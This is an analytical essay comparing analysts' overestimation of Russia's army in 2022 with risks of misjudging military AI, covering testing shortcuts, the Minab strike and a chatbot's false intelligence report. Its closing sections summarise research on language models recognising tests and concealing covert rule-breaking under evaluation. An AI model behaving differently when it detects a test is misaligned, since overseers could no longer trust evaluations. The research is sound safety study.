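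Many specialists had published warnings. In 2014 Dmitry Gorenburg wrote that Crimea showed nothing about whether Russian ground, naval and air units could work together against a capable enemy. Tor Bukkvoll wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. In 2017 Igor Sutyagin and Justin Bronk described problems with supply, manpower and morale in eastern Ukraine. Renz adds that such weaknesses are hard to measure, and that one can know about them without foreseeing their combined effect in a particular war.

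Renz and the CSIS study partly discuss different writings. Most of her examples date from 2014 to 2019, whereas the most confident forecasts date from the last months before the invasion. The same person could write both kinds. Renz lists Michael Kofman, an American specialist, among those who challenged exaggerated ideas about Russian "hybrid warfare". Strachan criticises an article Kofman co-wrote in February 2022, which said that Ukraine was too big for its weaker army to defend effectively. The specialists had evidently noticed Russia's weaknesses, but many gave them too little weight when forecasting a war.

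CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, published a reply to an earlier article by O'Brien, which granted that he asked important questions but said he misjudged both defence analysis and the Russia experts. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) responded to the CSIS study that wars are inherently hard to predict. Cohen and O'Brien reply that anyone who believed this should have been less certain beforehand. Suppose one analyst gave a quick Russian victory a 95% chance and another gave it 60%. The first then gave Kyiv's survival a 5% chance and the second gave it 40%, eight times as much, so Kyiv's survival is stronger evidence against the more confident forecast.

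Some of those forecasters say they were almost right. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, on the first day, and a quicker success there might have let a column rush into the capital. Cohen and O'Brien doubt the column would have done well in a large city full of armed defenders. They are probably right about the fighting, but nobody can know whether the government would have stayed in place if Russian tanks had arrived that evening.

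### What the Kremlin expected

Russia allowed ten days for the invasion and expected to be ready to annex Ukraine by August, according to captured plans that RUSI's researchers described in 2022. In *Ukraine's War of Endurance* (2026), Kofman similarly writes that Russia's leaders thought their forces could quickly encircle Kyiv and isolate the Ukrainian army, and that several days of strikes would shock the government into giving way. On the day of the invasion, Putin reportedly told Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, that it would be over in a few weeks (KiprInform, *Zelensky and Western officials underestimated Russia's plans ahead of 2022 Ukraine invasion*, citing the Guardian).

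These hopes depended heavily on beliefs about Ukrainians. Renz reports that the Kremlin expected to replace President Volodymyr Zelensky's government quickly and meet hardly any resistance. Russia's intelligence agencies compete for Putin's approval, and the British specialist Mark Galeotti had warned in 2016 that their officers shaped reports to please him. Some of the columns that drove towards Kyiv included riot police, who can control crowds but are of little use against artillery.

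In *A Brutal Examination*, Dalsjö, Jonsson and Norberg (2022) put wishful political thinking among the main causes of the failure, along with doctrine and corruption. In a passage reposted by Low (2022), they write that the Kremlin was so sure the build-up alone would make Ukraine and the West yield that nobody had worked out a proper invasion plan. The captured timetable suggests that some plan existed, but it was mostly a plan for occupying a country that would not fight for long.

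Faith in the army also contributed to the error. CEPA's *Russia's military has improved, the West should take note* traces the defence establishment's confidence to the reforms, to Chechnya and Syria, and to claims about new weapons, and says that Crimea strengthened it among Putin's inner circle. But no known record shows Putin citing a particular weapon as his reason to expect victory. In Van Evera's terms, the error was mostly an illusion about the enemy's will. The Ukrainian army was also confident, which puzzled Western analysts but fits Blainey's picture of two sides with conflicting estimates.

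### What failed

Russia's battalion tactical groups had too few infantrymen. Russia called the invasion a "special military operation" and had not mobilised, so units went in at peacetime strength or below, officially without their conscripts. In eastern Ukraine in 2014–15, separatist militias had done much of the front-line fighting for Russian regulars, as Syrians later did in Syria. The new army had therefore gained its reputation in wars where others supplied most of the infantry. The groups were a largely untested way of organising troops, though their tanks and guns were mostly familiar.

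Supply failures had even less to do with new technology. Early reports quoted in The Week's *How strong is Russia's army?* described armoured vehicles abandoned for lack of fuel and soldiers looking for food. Dalsjö and colleagues also list abysmal communications. Russia had bought a modern digital radio, the Azart, and planned to use it, but too few units had it or could use it properly. Many troops used unencrypted sets or mobile phones instead, which the Ukrainians could listen to.

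Russia's missiles are the closest parallel to the US Navy's error about its torpedo. Dalsjö and colleagues say that Russian cruise and ballistic missiles performed poorly. In March 2022 American officials told reporters that some types were failing up to 60% of the time, though they published no data. Even a reliable missile could hit an empty site, because Ukraine had moved many of its air defences shortly before the attack.

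Those air defences mattered a good deal. According to Wavell Room, Ukrainian crews moved before they resumed firing and appeared only briefly to shoot at Russian aircraft, which made them harder to hit. Kofman, in *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics*, notes that Russia did not carry out the campaign for control of the air that observers had expected. The failure was in how Russia used its air force. Its aircraft could fly and drop bombs, but the air force had little practice in the large, coordinated operations needed to find and destroy air defences, and the planners allowed only a few days for the job.

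RUSI's researchers found that secrecy left many Russian units only days or hours' notice that they were going to war, so they had little time to study routes, load supplies or coordinate with neighbouring units. According to Wavell Room, the columns north of Kyiv drove in administrative order, as if on a peacetime move. But secrecy also helped Russia surprise the Ukrainians, who had expected the main attack in the east, and gain its large advantage north of the capital. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023) traces other weaknesses to a military culture of centralised decisions and dishonesty, in which bad news is unlikely to reach senior commanders.

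Ukrainians' will to resist was the biggest thing the Kremlin missed, but it would not have stopped tanks without weapons and training. Outsiders misjudged some of Ukraine's military technology because they paid no attention to it. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled its number of artillery battalions and had the second-largest artillery force in Europe, after Russia's. It had ordered at least 650 launchers for Ukrainian-made anti-tank missiles, with about 7,000 missiles. Cohen and O'Brien also report that Kropyva, a Ukrainian system for directing artillery, helped to cut the time guns needed to deploy by 80%. British trainers had seen the army improve, but Strachan says that officials filed their reports as routine cooperation and did not use them to judge how Ukraine would fight.

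Several specialists say that the Russian army would have done much better if Putin and his security service had not imposed a plan that assumed Ukraine would quickly collapse. Cohen and O'Brien answer that bad logistics and exposed columns would have caused trouble under any plan, and that there is no evidence that the general staff objected. Russia's slow advance even after it accepted that it was in a long war gives them some support. Kofman cites an estimate that it took about 1,780 square miles of Ukraine in 2025, less than 1% of the country. But by then Ukraine had mobilised and received Western arms, and drones had made movement near the front very dangerous, so this is weak evidence about what a better plan could have achieved in February 2022.

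ECFR's *Brass tacks* concludes that the early failures came less from faulty equipment, doctrine or training than from dysfunctional civilian control of the Russian military. The evidence supports the part about equipment. Better trials of Russian weapons might have revealed unreliable missiles, but the army would still have been short of infantry, fuel and warning. Analysts also did not overrate every Russian capability. Russian jamming became a serious problem for Ukraine and ruined the accuracy of the Excalibur shell.

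### The Kinzhal

The Kinzhal missile is the clearest case of an overrated weapon. Cohen and O'Brien note that before the invasion, reports claimed there was no defence against it. A fighter launches it at high speed and altitude, and it then flies at several times the speed of sound, leaving defenders little time to react. Russia announced its first use in combat in March 2022, against an underground arms depot in western Ukraine.

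On 4 May 2023 a Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal missile near Kyiv. The Ukrainian air force announced this two days later, and the Pentagon confirmed it. On 16 May Ukraine claimed six more in one night, which Russia denied. The Patriot had performed poorly against Scuds in 1991, but this was a much improved version with an interceptor designed to hit ballistic missiles directly.

The claim that nothing could stop the Kinzhal was wrong in general but effectively true in Ukraine in February 2022, because Ukraine had no Patriots until April 2023. Even then, most of the country stayed exposed because a Patriot protects only a limited area. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had changed how its ballistic missiles flew in their last seconds and that Patriots were stopping fewer of them. Even if no Kinzhal could be intercepted, Russia had too few of them to decide the opening campaign.

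### The cost in delayed aid

Before the war, some analysts used Russia's supposed strength as an argument against arming Ukraine. In 2017 one opposed sending $50 million worth of American anti-tank missiles. A widely read article in January 2022 argued that any weapons Washington sent in the coming weeks would be largely irrelevant to the outcome. Cohen and O'Brien think such pessimism limited aid before the invasion and made governments hesitate afterwards. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nine Things Western Analysts Got Wrong About Russia and Its Invasion* similarly says that the West sent only light weapons, suitable for partisans, because it expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

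Renz accepts that the harm to Ukraine may have been terrible but says it is hard to verify with hindsight. The United States promised its first heavy howitzers in April 2022, soon after Russia's retreat from Kyiv, which is some evidence that the expectation of Ukraine's defeat had been holding them back. It promised Patriots only in December, long after that expectation had gone. Fear of nuclear escalation, small stocks and the time needed for training better explain the later delays. Strachan thinks that Putin's threats led Washington to deter itself, so the nuclear weapons in Putin's 2018 speech may have protected Russia more than the Kinzhal did.

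Ukraine's successes then encouraged the opposite mistake. Ukraine drove the Russians out of most of the Kharkiv region in September 2022 and retook the city of Kherson in November. Kofman writes that these gains raised hopes of a quick Ukrainian victory, and that Western governments made few preparations for a long war beyond the offensive planned for the summer of 2023. By then the Russians had dug in behind minefields, and the offensive failed.

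## Which lessons carry over to military AI?

The Kremlin wrongly expected a quick victory in 2022, and many of Ukraine's supporters made the same mistake a year later. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar, fears that artificial intelligence (AI) will encourage more such expectations. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, he argues that aggressors often attack because they have a theory of easy victory, which often depends on a new technology they believe they acquired first. AI might be especially tempting because it speeds up military operations and attacks on an enemy's command systems. A government could come to think it can remove the enemy's leaders in the first hours.

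### What "military AI" covers

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to warnings about AI in general. Armed forces use so many different systems under that name that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to railways or aircraft. Four kinds matter most here:

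| Kind of system | What it does | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Picks out tanks, ships or people in images and other sensor data | The target looks unlike the examples the software learned from |
| Drone guidance | Steers a drone or boat, sometimes after it has lost contact with its operator | The software misjudges its surroundings |
| Decision-support system | Sorts information and proposes targets or plans for a human to approve | It relies on records that are out of date |
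| Language model for staff work | Answers questions, summarises and drafts reports | It produces plausible statements that are false |

Clearview AI offered Ukraine a facial-recognition system built on ten billion images. Wood and colleagues say its overall reliability is unclear, but even a perfect record at matching faces would not help predict whether a chatbot can interpret a ship's cargo list.

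Some products combine several kinds of military AI. The American forces' Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, recognises objects in images and brings together data for commanders. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in the war on Iran, American commanders used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven has therefore been used in combat, but little is publicly known about whether Iran tried to deceive it.

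### Why the old mistakes might return

O'Hanlon supports his warning with a list of wars that includes Germany's in 1914 and 1941, the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Several of these fit his argument only in part. The younger Moltke feared a long war, and Putin mainly misjudged Ukrainians' will to fight. O'Hanlon suggests that the easy seizure of Crimea misled Putin, and he grants that quick victories sometimes happen. His list also leaves out crises in which a government trusted a new weapon and kept the peace. The cases support his view that a partial lead in AI will not make a quick victory predictable, but they give weaker support to the claim that faith in AI will cause a war.

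*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND dissertation, raises a similar worry for a different reason. It uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. The results suggest that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by improving the chances of success and partly by lowering the economic cost. This can happen even if no government is mistaken about the weapons. In the earlier example, a government with an even chance of winning stays at peace because war is worth 10 to it and peace is worth 20. If autonomous weapons really do raise its chance of winning to 0.6 and cut the cost of war from 40 to 30, war is worth 30 and the government attacks. Better testing would not prevent that war, and might encourage it by confirming that the weapons work.

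Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is more concerned with mistakes. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes how beliefs about a technology can change over its life. In an early period of hype, people think it works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, producing a "trust gap" in which people ignore its good advice. The goal is calibration, which means that people's beliefs about how well a system works are accurate.

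Small errors in officers' estimates of a system's accuracy matter a great deal when the system proposes many targets. If officers believe that 99% of the proposed targets are correct, they expect 10 mistakes among 1,000. If only 90% are correct, there will be about 100.

Trusting an automated system too little can also kill people. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust a warning system that reported an American nuclear attack.

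Horowitz's cycle fits several earlier military technologies fairly well, including the Sparrow missile, which American commanders overrated, and satellite navigation, which many people at first underrated. But an officer cannot tell from the cycle which stage a particular system has reached. Horowitz also writes mainly about nuclear forces, and he says there is hardly any evidence yet of how armed forces will use AI in them.

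In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology, argues that AI's success in business may be a poor guide to its success in war, because commercial AI depends on plentiful data, many opportunities to practise, and stable rules. An online shop can learn from millions of similar sales a day, and its customers rarely try to sabotage it. Wars are rare, information about them is poor, and the enemy has good reason to change its behaviour.

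Lindsay draws on a 1980s dispute over software, in which the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it while it is in use. The armed forces had flown programmers to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. But a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

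Parnas's argument applies best to the plan that O'Hanlon fears, a surprise attack that has to succeed at once. In a war that lasts for years, as in Ukraine, engineers can collect data and correct their software, though the enemy can adapt too. Lindsay's argument applies less to logistics and office work, which produce many regular records even in wartime. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly in such orderly settings. He was too dismissive when he joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. The pace of targeting in Iran came fairly close to that speed, but it did not bring the quick political success that Washington wanted.

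Herbert Lin treats AI separately from railguns and missile defence because he considers it a different kind of technology. He still sees similar optimism in how defence entrepreneurs present it, despite mixed results. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* he recommends independent reviews, funding in stages, and freedom for local units to experiment. This advice is about buying AI, so it bears only indirectly on decisions to go to war.

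### Why AI may not start a war this way

Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want their systems to work, and modern militaries test them strictly. He says the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But Horowitz expects states to take more risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and hit back.

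The AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. This addresses the fear that a machine will launch missiles. O'Hanlon fears that humans will choose war because they expect too much of their machines, a danger that remains even if humans stay in charge of the launch.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closer to O'Hanlon's question. It concludes that gaps in a state's knowledge of its rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after the two have begun fighting below the nuclear level. If that is right, misjudging AI is more likely to escalate a war than to start one. But this conclusion is about ignorance of a rival's AI, and a government could still attack because it overrates its own.

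RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Zachary Burdette and others, observes that more policymakers and analysts now believe AI will transform war, while researchers are only beginning to understand how. This uncertainty can make leaders cautious, but it also leaves room for optimists, because no settled evidence contradicts them.

No government is known to have chosen war because it trusted its AI. Even in the war on Iran, the White House's main mistake was about the country's rulers. O'Hanlon's warning is reasonable as a forecast, but no case supports it yet.

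### Shorter testing

Horowitz's expectation of strict testing has been harder to rely on since the Pentagon published its AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, but leaves the instructions to later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless Congress has written them into law. On 5 June a presidential memorandum repeated the demand for deployment within a month. It also called for reliable, controllable AI, but did not make any office responsible for ensuring this or direct any money to the work.

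The department's main reason for adopting AI is competition. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as wanting to "ensure we lead in military AI". According to a memo announcing the strategy, the department would give leading American models to its three million soldiers and civilians, including those who handle secrets. Officials argue that AI helps commanders decide faster and that the United States must not fall behind China.

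There are good arguments for some of this. Companies release new models so often that a year of testing could leave soldiers with an obsolete one, and wide use can reveal faults that a small trial would miss. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner. They also think that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely makes no sense for models that keep changing. But they object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment.

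Kuntz (2025) had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the department lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a set of tests on which leading models gave false answers to 27–85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, some invented answers up to 94% of the time. These tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model on the task it will perform.

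Testers can put thousands of questions to a language model in a month, so the number of trials need not be a problem, as it was for expensive torpedoes. Realistic trials are harder to arrange, and a 30-day limit leaves little time to do so. A useful trial would need secret and contradictory reports, tired analysts, and an opponent who plants false information. The risk of skipping a test also depends heavily on what the software does. Waiving a test for software that formats leave requests may save months at little risk, but a fault in software that proposes targets can kill people.

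The department also set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed it and had said nothing about the projects' progress. The demonstrations would have given some evidence of whether the systems worked, though the delay does not show that the systems failed.

Trials at sea have exposed faults in autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the sea.

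These accidents were embarrassing, but trials are the right place for them. The US Navy would have benefited from similar failures in trials of its Mark 14 torpedo before 1941. But nobody was jamming or shooting at the boats, so the trials tested basic reliability and gave little indication of how the boats would perform in battle. The trials also have almost no bearing on decision-support systems such as Maven.

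### The school at Minab

During the war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 civilians, including more than 120 children. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Indian magazine Business Today, Pentagon investigators found that years earlier an analyst had recorded in a digital tool that the site, a former naval facility, was now a school. Nobody had connected that tool to the main target database, so the information did not reach it.

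The role of AI is much less certain. Business Today also says that automated targeting and military planners relied on outdated images, but does not make clear whether the investigators concluded this. John Arquilla, the critic of the air campaign mentioned earlier, blames the pace of targeting. Neither account shows that an algorithm chose the school, or that staff working more slowly with the same database would have noticed the mistake.

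Old data caused similar errors before AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said that planners had used outdated maps and that the databases they checked did not show the embassy's new location. China rejected this explanation.

AI can make this old problem worse by reducing the time available to check each target. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven before 2026 needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If a staff handles 1,000 targets a day and each person works 12 hours, a staff of 2,000 has 24 hours of work available for each target, while a staff of 20 has about 14 minutes. These figures are illustrative and do not describe the staff that ran the Iran campaign. A commander could use the time AI saves to check targets more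 carefully. But if he uses all of it to strike more targets, people are less likely to notice each outdated record.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and an intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces saying that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

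Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence that CNN's sources described:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached a false conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
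4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

The account relies on anonymous sources. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, four of them described preparations to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have responded, and Beijing might only have protested.

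The report's format probably made the error harder to notice. Officers normally assume that an analyst has checked the sources behind a standard intelligence report, but here the AI produced a report that looked standard without that checking. BOL News adds that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, with no single system for verifying what the tools produce.

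Human analysts make such mistakes without chatbots too. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist. But the Iraq error survived months of argument among several agencies, whereas this one apparently came from one analyst and reached the point of military action before anyone examined it properly.

The ship incident is the closest any reported case has come to a war caused by misjudged AI. It does not fit O'Hanlon's warning, because nobody expected AI to defeat China. Instead, the analyst trusted a tool too much, and commanders then held a false belief about the ship's cargo. Van Evera's account of illusions of victory therefore explains little here. Petrov is a more useful comparison, because he stopped to ask whether his warning system could be wrong. Officials did the same in 2026, though only at the last moment.

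One source told CNN that this was not the only such error in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Some experienced officials said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

### Do young officers trust AI too much?

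Kahn and colleagues tested this tendency in future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part in an online experiment, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Each person judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft in pictures belonged to his own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, he did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change his answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

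Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in the easier rounds, where people could see the right answer for themselves. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice changed people's answers. For only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

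Part of the difference may still come from skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, about as many as they would have by guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The statistical adjustment allows for this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys were also three years apart, during which chatbots became common, and the cadets had more experience of AI. The experiment therefore cannot show that West Point's training made the difference.

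Cadets and the public seemed about equally likely to reject correct AI advice, doing so in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the totals suggest that they included people whose first answer was already right. If so, many of the apparent rejections came from people who already agreed with the AI.

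The results are some evidence against the claim that young people in the military will accept any machine recommendation. But the cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship had a harder task, since checking the answer meant going back through the intelligence. Even at the cadets' rate, an analyst would accept about one in twelve wrong recommendations.

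The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate. An officer who receives a new model 30 days after its release would need to know which tests the Barrier Removal Board had waived.

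## Where does the comparison with military AI fail?

The West Point cadets trusted well-tested AI advisers more, but an adviser deserves that trust only while its software remains the version the testers examined. Navies rarely have this worry about torpedoes, whose designs may stay the same for years. AI differs from older weapons in other ways too. Some make a mistaken war more likely, others make it less likely, and several could do either.

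### Software that changes after the trial

Developers may update a military AI system every few weeks. Even without an update, its performance can decline as conditions diverge from its training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that engineers who keep adjusting a system until it does well on one test range may make it worse elsewhere. A system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might then do badly in the tropics. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds that a language model's output is hard to predict even when the model works as intended.

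In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that such promises need supporting evidence, and asks how much confidence current test methods can justify.

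However, engineers can repair software quickly, as they did with the Patriot's clock. Suppose a system gets one update a month, and one update in twenty introduces a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The system will be faulty for an average of about two days a year if engineers find and fix each fault in three days, and about 54 days if they need three months.

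Frequent changes are therefore dangerous mainly when faults go unnoticed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think AI failures are hard to notice because people cannot easily see how a model reached its answer. Parnas's objection still holds for a surprise attack, which leaves no time for repairs.

### A combat record against weaker enemies

Some military AI has now been tested in war. Russia has widely used the Lancet, an exploding drone that can reportedly find targets by itself, and Ukraine has its own drones with AI targeting. Israel reportedly used software to draw up target lists in Gaza, and American commanders used Maven against Iran. This experience should make false optimism less likely, though how much less likely depends on the enemy.

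Ukraine provides the best evidence because both armies there jam, hide and adapt. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because they are all camouflaged. The same article puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%. Neither figure measures how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank.

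The war on Iran was good evidence that AI can help a strong air force find targets quickly, but not that hitting more targets leads to victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that strikes hit 13,000 targets in a month without bringing a conclusive victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. China would be a much harder opponent, since it could attack the satellites and data links that Maven depends on. Russia's air force had also gained its reputation against a weak enemy, the Syrian rebels.

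Even a disaster can be hard to interpret as a test of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to former military officials, human analysts missed the school at Minab. The compound was probably on a target list that American staff had compiled over decades. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have noticed the school's new walls and separate entrance, so on this account more AI could have prevented the strike. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, though other changes in the campaign could also have caused the increase.

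Small wars can also make governments more eager to acquire military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think such wars are likely to speed up competition over military AI by showing what the systems can do and spreading them to other countries. They are less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, which depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers may even seek conflicts to test their systems, but no known war began for that reason.

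### Nothing to count

Before 1914, general staffs could count each other's guns, even if they disagreed about what the guns would do. With AI, rivals may not even agree on how much the other side has. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI "escapes easy counting", so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A government may also be relying on systems that a secret cyberattack has already disabled. Two governments might then go to war, each thinking its chances were good, as in Blainey's account of how wars begin. In a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in data, code and private computing centres, where outsiders cannot easily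 see it.

However, counting weapons was never a reliable way to judge military strength. National totals of troops and aircraft misled analysts about Russia in 2022, for example. Governments can also estimate how many advanced chips a rival owns and how much electricity its data centres use. They can learn something from those figures about the models the rival could build, but very little about how well its army would use them.

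Uncertainty may also make leaders cautious. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. In the RAND volume, James Fearon argues that cyberattacks should make commanders less confident of any complex operation, since they cannot know whether the enemy has already broken into their systems. He thinks this worry could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides share it. But uncertainty can make leaders cautious only if they recognise how little they know, which American leaders failed to do before they invaded Iraq in 2003.

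### Models that recognise a test

Many language models can distinguish a test from real use, which a torpedo cannot do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one randomly chosen record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study did better than that developer's older ones. The study did not examine whether models acted differently when they recognised a test.

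*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 study of that question by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The study examined covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert behaviour became less common when the researchers added reasoning about being tested to a model's written thoughts, and more common when they suppressed such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

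Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead a tester. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, and the safety limit is 10%. The model passes, but in real use it misbehaves 25% of the time. Repeating the test would only measure the 5% more precisely. To find the difference, testers have to compare how the model behaves in settings that look like tests with how it behaves in settings that look like ordinary use.

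*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They found that what these models said about being tested had little influence on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that awareness of being tested made one open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test. A model may also respond to a test without mentioning it, and reading its written reasoning would not reveal this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that teaching models about evaluations during training may make them act more safely even when they say nothing about being tested.

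Testers have a partial remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the inside of the model, which an army that rents a commercial product may not have. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how far it pursues the goals its makers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

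None of these experiments used a military system, and a program that only labels tanks in photographs cannot recognize that it is being tested. The concern applies to language models that advise military staffs or act as agents. These models may also behave worse in a test than in real use, if they identify the test as a simulation with no real consequences. But a falsely reassuring result is more dangerous, because it gives officials a reason to use the system. Tests could mislead in similar ways before AI, as when American weapons trials used hand-picked "golden crews".

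### One model in many places

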